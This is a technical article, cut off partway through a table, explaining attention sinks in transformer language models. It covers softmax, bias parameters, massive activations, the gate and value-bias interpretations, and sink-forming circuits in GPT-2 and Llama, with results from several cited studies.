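# Attention sinks and bias-like tokens in transformers under distribution shift

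## Attention, bias terms and distribution shift

An attention sink is a token in a transformer's input that receives a large share of attention from many later tokens, even though its content is of little use to them. In most transformer language models, the sink is the first token. The start of an input varies much less than the rest, so a model can get a nearly constant quantity from that position, as an ordinary network layer does from a bias parameter. Unlike a bias parameter, which is fixed after training, this quantity depends on the input, which changes with every use.

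### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. This running total is called the token's residual stream. The updates come from feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, and from attention, which moves information from one token to another.

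An attention layer contains several heads, which run side by side. Every head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token j, which gives a score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the query. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

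The head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

oᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

The larger αᵢⱼ is, the more token i "attends to" token j. In models that write from left to right, a causal mask blocks each token from using the tokens after it, so the sums stop at i. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to the first. Another learned matrix combines the outputs of the heads, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

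Softmax divides each numerator by the sum of all the numerators, so the weights are positive and add up to 1, and a head must always attend to something. The weights depend only on differences between scores. If 100 tokens all have the same low score, each still gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds the plain average of their values to the residual stream. The head can instead add almost nothing if one token has a much higher score and a value vector close to zero. For example, if the first token's score is 7 higher than each of the other 99, it gets about 92% of the weight.

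In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) explain that softmax weights must add up to 1, so surplus attention has to go somewhere, and that training most easily sends it to the first tokens because nearly all other tokens can see them. An experiment by Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, supports the first half of that account. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, whose weights need not add up to 1, and no sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters. They say only that the softmax constraint explains sinks "at least partially".

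### Bias parameters and their removal

An ordinary layer computes y = Wx + b. The matrix W multiplies the input x, and the layer adds the learned bias vector b regardless of the input. When x is zero, the output is b, so the bias acts as a default output.

An attention layer can have three bias vectors, one each for queries, keys and values. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) derived the effect of each in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*. The value bias adds the same fixed vector to every output, because the attention weights sum to 1. The query bias changes the weights, because it raises the scores of some keys more than others. The key bias has no effect, because it adds the same number to every score for a given query and softmax ignores a uniform addition. They checked the algebra on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, by overwriting each vector with random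 numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences stayed at 96.4% with a random key bias, but fell to 70.1% with a random query bias and to 49.1%, about chance, with a random value bias.

To absorb spare attention, a sink needs a high score at one position and not at the others. The null result for keys matters here because a vector added to every key cannot create that difference, while a single token can.

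Many current models have no bias parameters in their attention layers, usually because removing them is thought to make training more stable. Chowdhery and colleagues reported this effect in 2022, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives it as the background to the same choice in Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that removing the biases caused no loss in language modelling or on downstream tasks. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) counted 47 model architectures in the Hugging Face transformers library that take at least one core block from Llama's code, though he warns that shared code measures reuse and not influence on design.

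The first generation of Alibaba's Qwen models dropped most biases but kept those on queries, keys and values. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says these were kept to improve extrapolation, meaning performance on texts longer than those in training. The Qwen Team removed them too in Qwen3 and added a normalisation of queries and keys to keep training stable, as they describe in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

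The absence of bias parameters is at most one of several influences on whether a model develops attention sinks. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has bias parameters in its attention layers and still has strong sinks.

### Counting sinks

In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) characterize sinks mainly by the mismatch between how much attention a token receives and how little information it carries, not by high attention alone. In left-to-right language models, sinks are the first token, delimiters such as full stops, and words with little meaning of their own. In models that process images, they are patches of empty background.

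Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. This token has no content and is the same every time. Sinks do not depend on it, since Gu and colleagues found strong sinks on the first token in sequences without a BOS token. Sink tokens often also carry massive activations, which are entries in the residual stream hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical.

To compare models, Gu and colleagues defined a sink rate. For each head, take the weight that every token in a sequence gives to the first token, and average:

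a = (α₁₁ + α₂₁ + … + αₙ₁) / n

This average is the head's sink weight. The sink rate is the proportion of the model's heads whose sink weight exceeds a threshold ε. Gu and colleagues chose ε = 0.3 but acknowledge that there is no principled way to select the best value. They also advise keeping the sequence length fixed, because the sink rate tends to fall as sequences get longer.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to Meta's Llama 3.1 family, using a much stricter threshold of 0.8 and 170 prompts that each began with the BOS token.

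| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Sink rate at ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

In the largest model, about 12,600 heads put an average of more than four-fifths of their attention on a token that carries no content. Barbero and colleagues take the increase in sinks with model size as support for their view that sinks limit over-mixing, the blurring of token representations through repeated averaging. However, three models are weak evidence of a trend, and Gu and colleagues, with the looser threshold, saw clearer sinks in larger models in only one of the five families they compared. The measured sink rate also depends heavily on the threshold. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the smallest model in the table, has a sink rate of 99.02% at ε = 0.3.

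### From "no-op" to "attention sink"

Attention sinks were observed before they were named. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (April 2019), Vig reported that many heads in GPT-2 put all their attention on the first token. He interpreted this as a "null pattern" that appears when the text lacks the feature a head responds to, and suggested giving models a dedicated null position. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (June 2019), Vig and Yonatan Belinkov found that an average of 57% of attention in the small GPT-2 went to the first token, and that the figure was above 97% in some heads. They excluded this attention from their analysis because they considered it uninformative.

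The same month, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) published *What Does BERT Look At?*, a closer study of BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions and so has no causal mask. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens through the model, whose input has a separator token, [SEP], after each passage. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. If attention had been spread evenly, a token that occurs twice would have received about 1/64 of it.

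Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to the separator token [SEP] is a no-op, a step that leaves a token's representation almost unchanged when the head's function does not apply. They based this on the behaviour of specialised heads. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, and words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. They also found that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to [SEP] had very little effect on BERT's prediction error. More than 90% of [SEP]'s own attention went to itself and the other [SEP], which is evidence against the alternative explanation that it gathers a summary of the passage for other tokens to read, since it would then be expected to attend broadly to the passage.

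*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of the BERT literature, reported that attention to special tokens looked much less important when researchers also took into account the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. This is a reason for caution about raw weights. The survey still listed the function of these tokens as an open problem.

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023 after trying to make chatbots run indefinitely on limited memory. They kept only the most recent tokens, and the models' output collapsed as soon as the first few tokens were discarded. Xiao recalls in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* that he took the name from graph theory, where a sink is a node with incoming connections but no outgoing ones.

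The collapse is compatible with the BERT result because the two experiments tested different things. Clark and colleagues measured the effect of small changes in attention to a token that stayed in place. Xiao and colleagues removed the token, and the attention it had received went to other tokens, whose values are not close to zero.

### Position: RoPE and NoPE

The attention formula ignores order, so token i receives the same weighted average however the earlier tokens are arranged. Llama, Qwen and many other models supply order through rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair, as a point on a plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero,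 Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) gives the angle for pair k at position i as i × θ^(−2(k−1)/d) radians, where θ is a constant called the base and d is the number of entries in each query or key. The first pair turns one radian per token, and the last only about 1/θ. With the original base of 10,000, the slowest pair needs more than 50,000 tokens for one revolution, so training on texts of 4,096 tokens covers less than half a radian of its range. Longer inputs produce angles that never occurred in training. Developers often raise the base for this reason, and the Qwen Team raised it from 10,000 to 1,000,000 when they extended Qwen3's training texts from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

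A NoPE model has no position embedding, but it can still get token order from the causal mask because each token averages over a different number of predecessors. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), Kazemnejad and colleagues compared NoPE with rotary and several other encodings on reasoning and mathematical tasks, and found that NoPE generalised best to inputs longer than those in training. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, handled longer texts better than its rotary counterpart, but its prediction error still rose. Since NoPE models have no rotation angles, unfamiliar angles cannot explain every failure on long inputs.

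### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives later, which are called out-of-distribution. The most studied shift here is in input length. A longer input changes the rotation angles and adds terms to the denominator of the softmax. If the first token takes 92% of the weight among 100 tokens because its score is 7 higher than the others, it would take about 10% among 10,000 tokens with the same lead. Trained models may well adjust their scores as the text grows, so this calculation shows the effect of length alone and does not predict how much weight the first token would actually lose.

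The number of delimiters and other structural tokens can change independently of length. A spreadsheet or chat transcript may contain many times more line breaks and end-of-turn markers than a page of a novel with the same token count. A model that uses such tokens as sinks then has many sinks instead of the few it usually had in training. Special tokens can also be missing because a program omits the BOS token or deletes the oldest part of a conversation to save memory.

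Subject matter seems to affect sinks least. Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate on 17 kinds of text from the Pile, a large training dataset, and found negligible differences. In Llama 3 8B, random tokens lowered the rate only from 99.02% to 91.23%, but repeating a single token lowered it to zero. Unfamiliar topics can still cause problems when the sink is stable, because the signal from the text may weaken while the sink's constant contribution stays the same.

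None of these changes affect a bias parameter, because it is part of the model, not the input. If a model instead gets a constant from a token, what happens when that token is absent, duplicated, outnumbered or outweighed? If performance collapses at the same time, how much of the collapse does the change in the token cause?

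## How a token can do the work of a bias parameter

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that language models use sink tokens to add a nearly constant vector to the output of attention. Later work confirmed that the source of this vector is nearly constant, but showed that the amount a head adds can vary widely and that the vector is often close to zero.

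### Splitting the attention output

Sun and colleagues split a head's output into the part that comes from the tokens on which attention concentrates, here the set S, and the part that comes from all the others:

oᵢ = Σ(j in S) αᵢⱼvⱼ + Σ(j not in S) αᵢⱼvⱼ

The sum over S is the implicit bias term. In Llama 2 7B, on the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where S contains the word "Summer" and the first full stop, this sum was nearly identical for every token. Within a given layer, it also changed very little across four other short prompts. These plots cover one model and a handful of sentences, so they are weak evidence about long or unusual inputs.

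With a single sink s, the formula becomes simpler. The sink takes a share αᵢₛ of the attention, which leaves 1 − αᵢₛ for the rest. If cᵢ is the average of the other tokens' values, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1, then:

oᵢ = αᵢₛvₛ + (1 − αᵢₛ)cᵢ

The implicit bias term αᵢₛvₛ is constant across queries and inputs only if the value vector vₛ and the sink weight αᵢₛ are both constant. The evidence that vₛ is constant is much stronger than the evidence that αᵢₛ is.

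### Why the sink's value vector is nearly constant

All queries in one input use the same sink value vector vₛ, so it can only differ between inputs. If the sink is a BOS token at the start, vₛ is as fixed as a parameter, however long or unusual the text that follows. This is because the first token attends only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on which token it is.

This argument does not cover inputs that begin with an ordinary word, or sinks later in the text, such as a full stop. Massive activations explain why the value vector is nearly constant in these cases too. Sun and colleagues count an entry in the residual stream as massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, they found at most four massive entries among roughly 40,000 for a short prompt. These were always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token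 and the first full stop or line break. They appeared in layer 2 and stayed nearly the same size until layer 30 of 32.

Across 100 long sequences, the two largest entries in this model averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0, or about 5.5% of the mean's magnitude in both cases. In Llama 2 13B the variation was only about 1%. A median-sized entry in the 7B model averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

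Normalisation removes much of the remaining variation. Before each attention layer, Llama divides a token's vector by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries per vector. If two of them are 2,557 and −1,507 and the rest are of ordinary size, the RMS is about 46, nearly all of it due to those two massive entries. The division turns them into about 55 and −32, and turns an ordinary entry of 0.2 into 0.004. Making both massive entries 5% larger would also raise the RMS by about 5%, so the result would barely change. The input to the head's value matrix is therefore almost the same whatever word the token represents.

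Two later studies confirmed this for the whole vector. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, measured the variance of each entry of the normalised vector across inputs to Llama 2 7B. It was about 0.0001 for sink tokens and about 1 for ordinary tokens. Replacing the sink's vector with a precomputed average did not reduce the model's performance. They also built a compression method that sets the sink tokens to zero and inserts stored keys and values in their place, much as if these were parameters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the vectors of different tokens with massive activations differ before the layer that creates the activations but point in almost exactly the same direction after it.

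### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

To test whether models depend on these entries, Sun and colleagues overwrote them in the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model as normal. They then recorded perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
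|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized entries to zero had no effect. The models therefore depend on the massive entries, but not on their small variations between texts. The means came from a different dataset than the test texts, so the constant also works across ordinary collections of English text. The experiment did not include the larger shifts described in the previous section, such as missing or duplicated tokens.

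Sun and colleagues ran a related test on image models, fixing entire tokens instead of a few entries. Some image models have registers, which are extra learned tokens added to the input. The researchers replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. The largest model they tested, a version of Meta's DINOv2, classified 87.0% of images correctly both before and after the change.

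The mean intervention fixes the sink's key and value vₛ, but the sink weight αᵢₛ can still vary because each later token compares its own query with the sink's key. The result is therefore strong evidence that vₛ can be constant, but not that the product αᵢₛvₛ is constant.

The zero intervention changes the sink's key and value at the same time, so the collapse could come from losing an added vector or from attention going to other tokens. It also produces a hidden state unlike any the model had in training, which may separately harm performance.

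### An additive constant or a gate

A small example shows how much the sink weight can change while the sink stays the same. Suppose a sink has a score of 6 and there are 100 content tokens with a score of 0. Since e⁶ is about 403, the sink's weight is:

403 / (403 + 100) = 0.80

Now add a token that matches the query and has a score of 9. Since e⁹ is about 8,103, the sink's weight falls to:

403 / (403 + 100 + 8,103) = 0.05

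The sink's contribution has fallen from 0.80vₛ to 0.05vₛ, even though its key, value and score have not changed. A bias parameter would have added its full vector both times.

If vₛ is close to zero, the sink adds almost nothing in either case and only reduces the contribution of the other tokens. The head's output is 0.20cᵢ without the match and 0.95cᵢ with it. The sink then acts as a gate, scaling the head's result by a factor between 0 and 1 before it reaches the residual stream.

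Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derived a formula for this gate:

1 − αᵢₛ = σ(Lᵢ − sᵢₛ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), sᵢₛ is the sink's score, and Lᵢ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the other tokens' scores. In the example, Lᵢ is ln 100, or about 4.6, so the gate is σ(−1.4) = 0.20. With the matching token, Lᵢ is about 9.0 and the gate is σ(3.0) = 0.95. Lᵢ also increases with the number of tokens, so on longer inputs the sink would lose weight, as described earlier, and the gate would open even if no token matched the query.

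Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was close to zero in several models with standard attention. Setting it to exactly zero barely reduced performance, which supports the gate interpretation for those models.

A head can also combine the two roles. The formula for the output with one sink can be rearranged as:

oᵢ = vₛ + (1 − αᵢₛ)(cᵢ − vₛ)

In this form, vₛ is the head's default output, and the gate determines how far the rest of the text moves the output away from it. If vₛ is zero, the default is to add nothing, which is a no-op. If vₛ is nonzero and the sink weight is steady, the sink adds a constant vector and reduces the text's contribution by a constant factor. Su and colleagues' survey puts the no-op and implicit bias theories under separate headings, but this formula covers both.

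The available evidence suggests that sink weights often vary. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* that attention to sinks in Llama 2 7B ranged from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens. This range includes differences between heads, which are compatible with each head adding its own constant. Variation within a single head rules out an additive constant. A clear example is the BERT head described earlier, which links direct objects to their verbs and whose sink weight depends on the word's grammatical role.

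### A value bias or a key bias

Sun and colleagues interpreted the sink mainly as a value bias, which adds a fixed vector to the output. Gu and colleagues interpreted it as a key bias, an extra key that competes with the others for attention. This key absorbs surplus attention and need not add anything to the output. It differs from the bias vector in an ordinary layer, which is added to every key and so has no effect on attention.

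Gu and colleagues found that the first token in Llama 3 8B had a much longer residual vector than other tokens, but much shorter key and value vectors. It still got a high attention score because its key pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens. Chen and colleagues found the same arrangement in Llama 2 7B, where the cosine similarity with ordinary queries was about 0.50 for the sink's key and about −0.20 for ordinary keys. They also found that the value matrix shrinks the sink's vector to almost nothing.

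The original plots came from the same model as that last result. If the sink's value vector is very short, its contribution will look similar for every query even when the sink weight varies, so the plots are compatible with either interpretation.

Training experiments separate the two more clearly. Sun and colleagues trained three versions of a small GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens each:

- a standard model
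- a model with a learned sink token at the start of every sequence
- a model in which every head has an extra learned key k′ and value v′ that belong to no token.

All three models reached the same validation score, but massive activations disappeared only in the model with k′ and v′. In that model, most attention went to k′, even in the first layer. The result suggests that massive activations in GPT-2 serve a function that k′ and v′ can serve instead. Since the experiment added both at once, it does not show which of them matters.

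An experiment in the paper's appendix is evidence against the idea that the model needs only a constant value bias. Massive activations remained when Sun and colleagues added only a learned vector v′ to each head's output, although v′ would have supplied that bias. They also remained when the team fixed both k′ and v′ at zero.

Gu and colleagues tested keys and values separately in Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters.

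| Added to each head | Sink rate, first token | Sink rate, added key | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.18% | – | 3.73 |
| Learned key and learned value | 0.04% | 72.76% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 0.00% | 73.34% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | 17.53% | – | 3.73 |

A learned key whose value is exactly zero completely replaced the first token as the attention sink without increasing prediction error. A learned value alone made almost no difference. Massive activations disappeared in both models with a learned key and remained in the model with only a learned value. These results are the best evidence that, at least in small models, the sink mainly provides a place for surplus attention.

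Gu and colleagues then gave the added key a fixed, nonzero value vector. The added key was a sink in 70.03% of heads when the vector had length 1, 44.43% at length 5, and 1.51% at length 20. At length 20, the first token became a sink again in 25.88% of heads. They suggest that a model has difficulty cancelling the effect of a large fixed vector, so it learns to use the first token instead. However, they chose the vector arbitrarily and used the same one in every head. The experiment shows that models avoid a large vector they have no use for, but a head might still use one it had learned.

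### Separating the gate from the added vector

An extra key and value add a vector to a head's output and reduce the text's contribution to it. An and colleagues separated these two effects by training five small GPT-2 models with different attention formulas. Below, cᵢ is the output of standard attention, αᵢ′ is the weight on the extra key, and g is a learned scaling factor that depends on the input.

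| Head output | Effect | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| cᵢ | Standard attention | Remain |
| cᵢ + v′ | Adds a constant vector | Remain |
| cᵢ + αᵢ′v′ | Adds a vector in varying amounts | Remain |
| (1 − αᵢ′)cᵢ + αᵢ′v′ | Adds a vector and scales the text's contribution | Disappear |
| g × cᵢ | Scales the text's contribution | Disappear |

Massive activations disappeared only in the two models that could scale the contribution of the text. An and colleagues conclude that the outliers act as context-dependent scaling factors rather than fixed biases. Comparing the third and fourth formulas is especially informative, because both add αᵢ′v′ but only the fourth reduces cᵢ.

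The zero key and zero value in the earlier GPT-2 experiment also provide a gate, but they did not prevent massive activations, possibly because this gate is harder to close. A key fixed at zero has a score of 0 for every query, so a head has to push the scores of all the other tokens well below zero to close the gate. With a learned key, the head can raise a single score instead.

These experiments identify what makes small models develop massive activations during training. They do not rule out that a trained model also uses the vector its sink adds. The GPT-2 models had about 124 million parameters, and larger models could use their sinks differently.

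### Different heads, different roles

Research on image models suggests that both interpretations are correct, for different heads. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish no-op sinks from "broadcast" sinks, which give many tokens the same non-zero vector. They first proved a limit on how long a no-op sink's value vector can be. If a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, and the length of its output is at most δ, then:

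‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

V is the length of the longest value vector in the head. For example, if the sink gets 95% of the attention and the output is no longer than 5% of V, the sink's value vector can be at most about 11% of V, because the remaining tokens have too little weight to cancel a longer one. A head that attends almost entirely to a sink with a long value vector must therefore be adding something.

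Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in the largest DINOv2 model. Most sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as the baseline. Deeper layers had sinks with value vectors of ordinary length, which added nearly the same vector to every token.

They then replaced the sinks' values and measured the change in the image's final representation. For no-op sinks, it made little difference whether the replacement was zero, the head's average sink value or a sink value from another image, but an ordinary token's value caused much more disruption. For broadcast sinks, replacing the value with zero changed the representation substantially, so the model was using the added vector. The average sink value, or one from another image, had a much smaller effect than an ordinary token's value, so the added vector was largely the same for different images, as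 the value-bias interpretation predicts.

There is less evidence for a value bias in language models. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's contribution as a shared bias in models that process several kinds of input, such as video and audio. Strengthening the component of each head's output along the sink's value vector consistently improved performance. The sink's direction may therefore be useful, but this result does not show how much the unmodified model relies on it.

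### Sinks without massive activations

Sun and colleagues also argued in 2024 that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on the tokens where they occur. Sun, Canziani and colleagues revised this claim in 2026. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the type of normalisation.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink rate | Perplexity |
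|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a bounded function that acts on each entry separately, so a few huge entries cannot suppress the others. The model that used it had the highest sink rate of the four, although its largest activation was only 4% of the standard model's. It used the first token as a stable reference point too, but produced the sink by a different mechanism.

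Massive activations are therefore the usual way to make a sink in models with standard normalisation, but sinks can form without them. This means that their disappearance in the GPT-2 experiments does not prove that the model stopped using its first token as a sink. The sink rates reported by Gu and colleagues are more direct evidence that an extra key can replace the first token as the sink.

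## How a model marks the token it will use

A head can send its spare attention to one token only if that token's key differs from the others in the same way in every text. Texts begin with different words, so the first word can't supply this difference. In most of the models studied so far, the difference comes from the causal mask, which leaves the first token with nothing to attend to but itself. GPT-2 relies mainly on a position vector, and one Mistral model on the BOS token. These cues fail under different changes to the input.

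### The first token's unmixed output

The first token attends only to itself, so its weight α₁₁ is 1 in every head, and each head returns the token's own value vector. Every later token receives an average of several value vectors, which preserves what the vectors have in common and cancels much of what differs between them.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimated the size of this effect with a simple model. They assumed that every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine similarity a with one shared direction, and is otherwise random. The expected squared length of a head's output is then:

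E‖oᵢ‖² = a² + (1 − a²)(αᵢ₁² + αᵢ₂² + … + αᵢᵢ²)

For the first token, the sum of squared weights is 1, so the output has length 1. For a token that attends evenly to ten tokens, the sum is 0.1. If a² is 0.5, the output for that token has a squared length of 0.55 and a length of about 0.74. The average length of the first attention layer's output declined similarly in Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token, from 0.87 at the first token to 0.73 four tokens later and 0.59 after about sixty.

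Length is only part of the signal. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what causes sinks by giving other tokens the first token's properties. They blocked a token in the middle of a text (index 10) from attending to anything before it, and left the attention of all later tokens unchanged. The blocked token became a sink in both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

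In a second test, they let the token attend normally but multiplied the difference between its attention output and the average output by a large factor. This also created a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, so a longer vector is not enough. The mark seems to be an output far from the average.

### From a weak mark to a strong key

A difference of a third in length is slight, and later layers have to detect and enlarge it. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages in this process. In Llama 2, the first attention layer moves first tokens and later tokens into separate regions of the vector space, and a single neuron in the first feed-forward network (one unit of its hidden layer) separates the two groups perfectly. A few neurons in a later layer then add very large values to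 the marked token. When Yona and colleagues set these neurons to zero, the first token's vector became much shorter.

Li and colleagues traced the second stage in Llama 2 7B. Neuron 7890 in the second layer's feed-forward network has unusually large input weights and responds strongly only to the first token. Most of its output weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one for dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions where this model has massive activations.

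The growth is so abrupt because of how these networks multiply. Llama's feed-forward networks compute two projections of their input and multiply one by the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that, for the dimensions with massive activations, both projections respond to nearly the same direction s. The output in dimension k is then roughly:

outputₖ ≈ λₖ(s · x)²

Here x is the token's normalised vector and λₖ is a very large constant. Doubling the token's alignment with s quadruples the output, while a token with little alignment produces almost no output. The affected dimensions share the direction s, so they spike together in fixed proportions. Near the end of the network, other layers add values of the opposite sign and cancel the spikes.

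At the input to the third layer, after normalisation and its learned rescaling, dimension 2533 of the first token's vector was about 263 times the average size of an entry. A key is the product of this vector and the key matrix, so the first token's key is approximately one row of that matrix multiplied by a constant, and it is almost the same for every text. In heads whose queries tend to point in the direction of this key, the first token's score is positive for nearly every later token.

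This last step also requires large enough query and key vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with different vector sizes, and the sink rate rose from 4.1% with 8 entries per head to 46.0% with 128. They suggest that small vectors leave too little space to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys.

In tests of seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98.4% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed at the start of the input, but they rarely did so elsewhere. Most items that did not develop them at the start were rare characters from scripts with little training data, and their embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values.

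Delimiters such as full stops can acquire the same mark because of which token they are. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, whatever comes before them, so their outputs also contain little from other tokens. This alone does not explain why only the first full stop in a text had massive activations in Llama 2 7B, since later full stops start with the same embedding.

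### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned vector pᵢ to the embedding of the token at position i before the first layer, instead of using a rotary embedding. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the model's sink to the query bias, the first feed-forward network and the key matrices.

The first feed-forward network turns p₁, the vector for the first position, into a signal with three extreme entries, in dimensions 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Ran-Milo and colleagues call the sum of p₁ and the network's response to it the effective positional encoding. In later layers, the key matrices have large weights for these three dimensions and turn the signal into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the head's query bias.

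The effect of this alignment is visible if the bias b is separated from the rest of the query. Leaving out the scaling by √d, the score is:

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · kⱼ + b · kⱼ

The second term does not depend on the token that is attending. If b · k₁ is large, every later token gives the first token a higher score. A key bias could not do this, as explained earlier.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part by altering it in the trained 124-million-parameter model. They used 300 excerpts of 40 tokens, split equally among film reviews, mathematical problems and computer code. The table gives the average attention from the second half of each excerpt to its first token, in layers 4 to 11.

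| Intervention | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set every query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace p₁ with p₂ at the first position | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Swap the transformed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Set the key weights for the three extreme dimensions to zero | 0.367 |
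| Set the key weights for three random dimensions to zero | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |

Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the directions of the two transformed signals in the first feed-forward network's output and kept their size the same. This removed the whole sink from the first position, judged against the roughly 0.034 of attention the first token would receive if these tokens spread their attention evenly. Swapping the raw position vectors at the same point did almost nothing, so the later layers respond to the transformed signal. It made no difference which word came first.

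The other two parts matter less. The first token still received seven times an even share of attention without query biases, and eleven times an even share without the three key weights. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute. Skipping every feed-forward network is also a crude test, because it disrupts much more than the position signal.

None of the three parts is necessary for sinks in general. Llama has sinks but no query biases, and Gu and colleagues found sinks in models with no position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite a study that found them in transformers without feed-forward networks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with extra attention layers in place of those networks, and its sink rate was 73.9%, compared with 46.0% for their standard model.

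These were different models, trained without the missing part from the start. They show that a model can learn to form a sink in another way, but not that GPT-2 could recover its sink after losing a part once trained. An edit that removes the sink from one model may therefore do nothing in another.

### Moving the BOS token in rotary models

In models that begin every text with BOS, the first token is always the same, has the first rotary position, and attends only to itself. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) separated these three properties in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, using 100 Wikipedia excerpts of 64 tokens each.

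They first swapped BOS with the token at position 16, so the text began with an ordinary token. The table gives the sink rate at each position, using the threshold of 0.3.

| Model | Position 1, normal order | Position 1, after swap | Position 16, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 98.3% | 16.8% | 63.8% |

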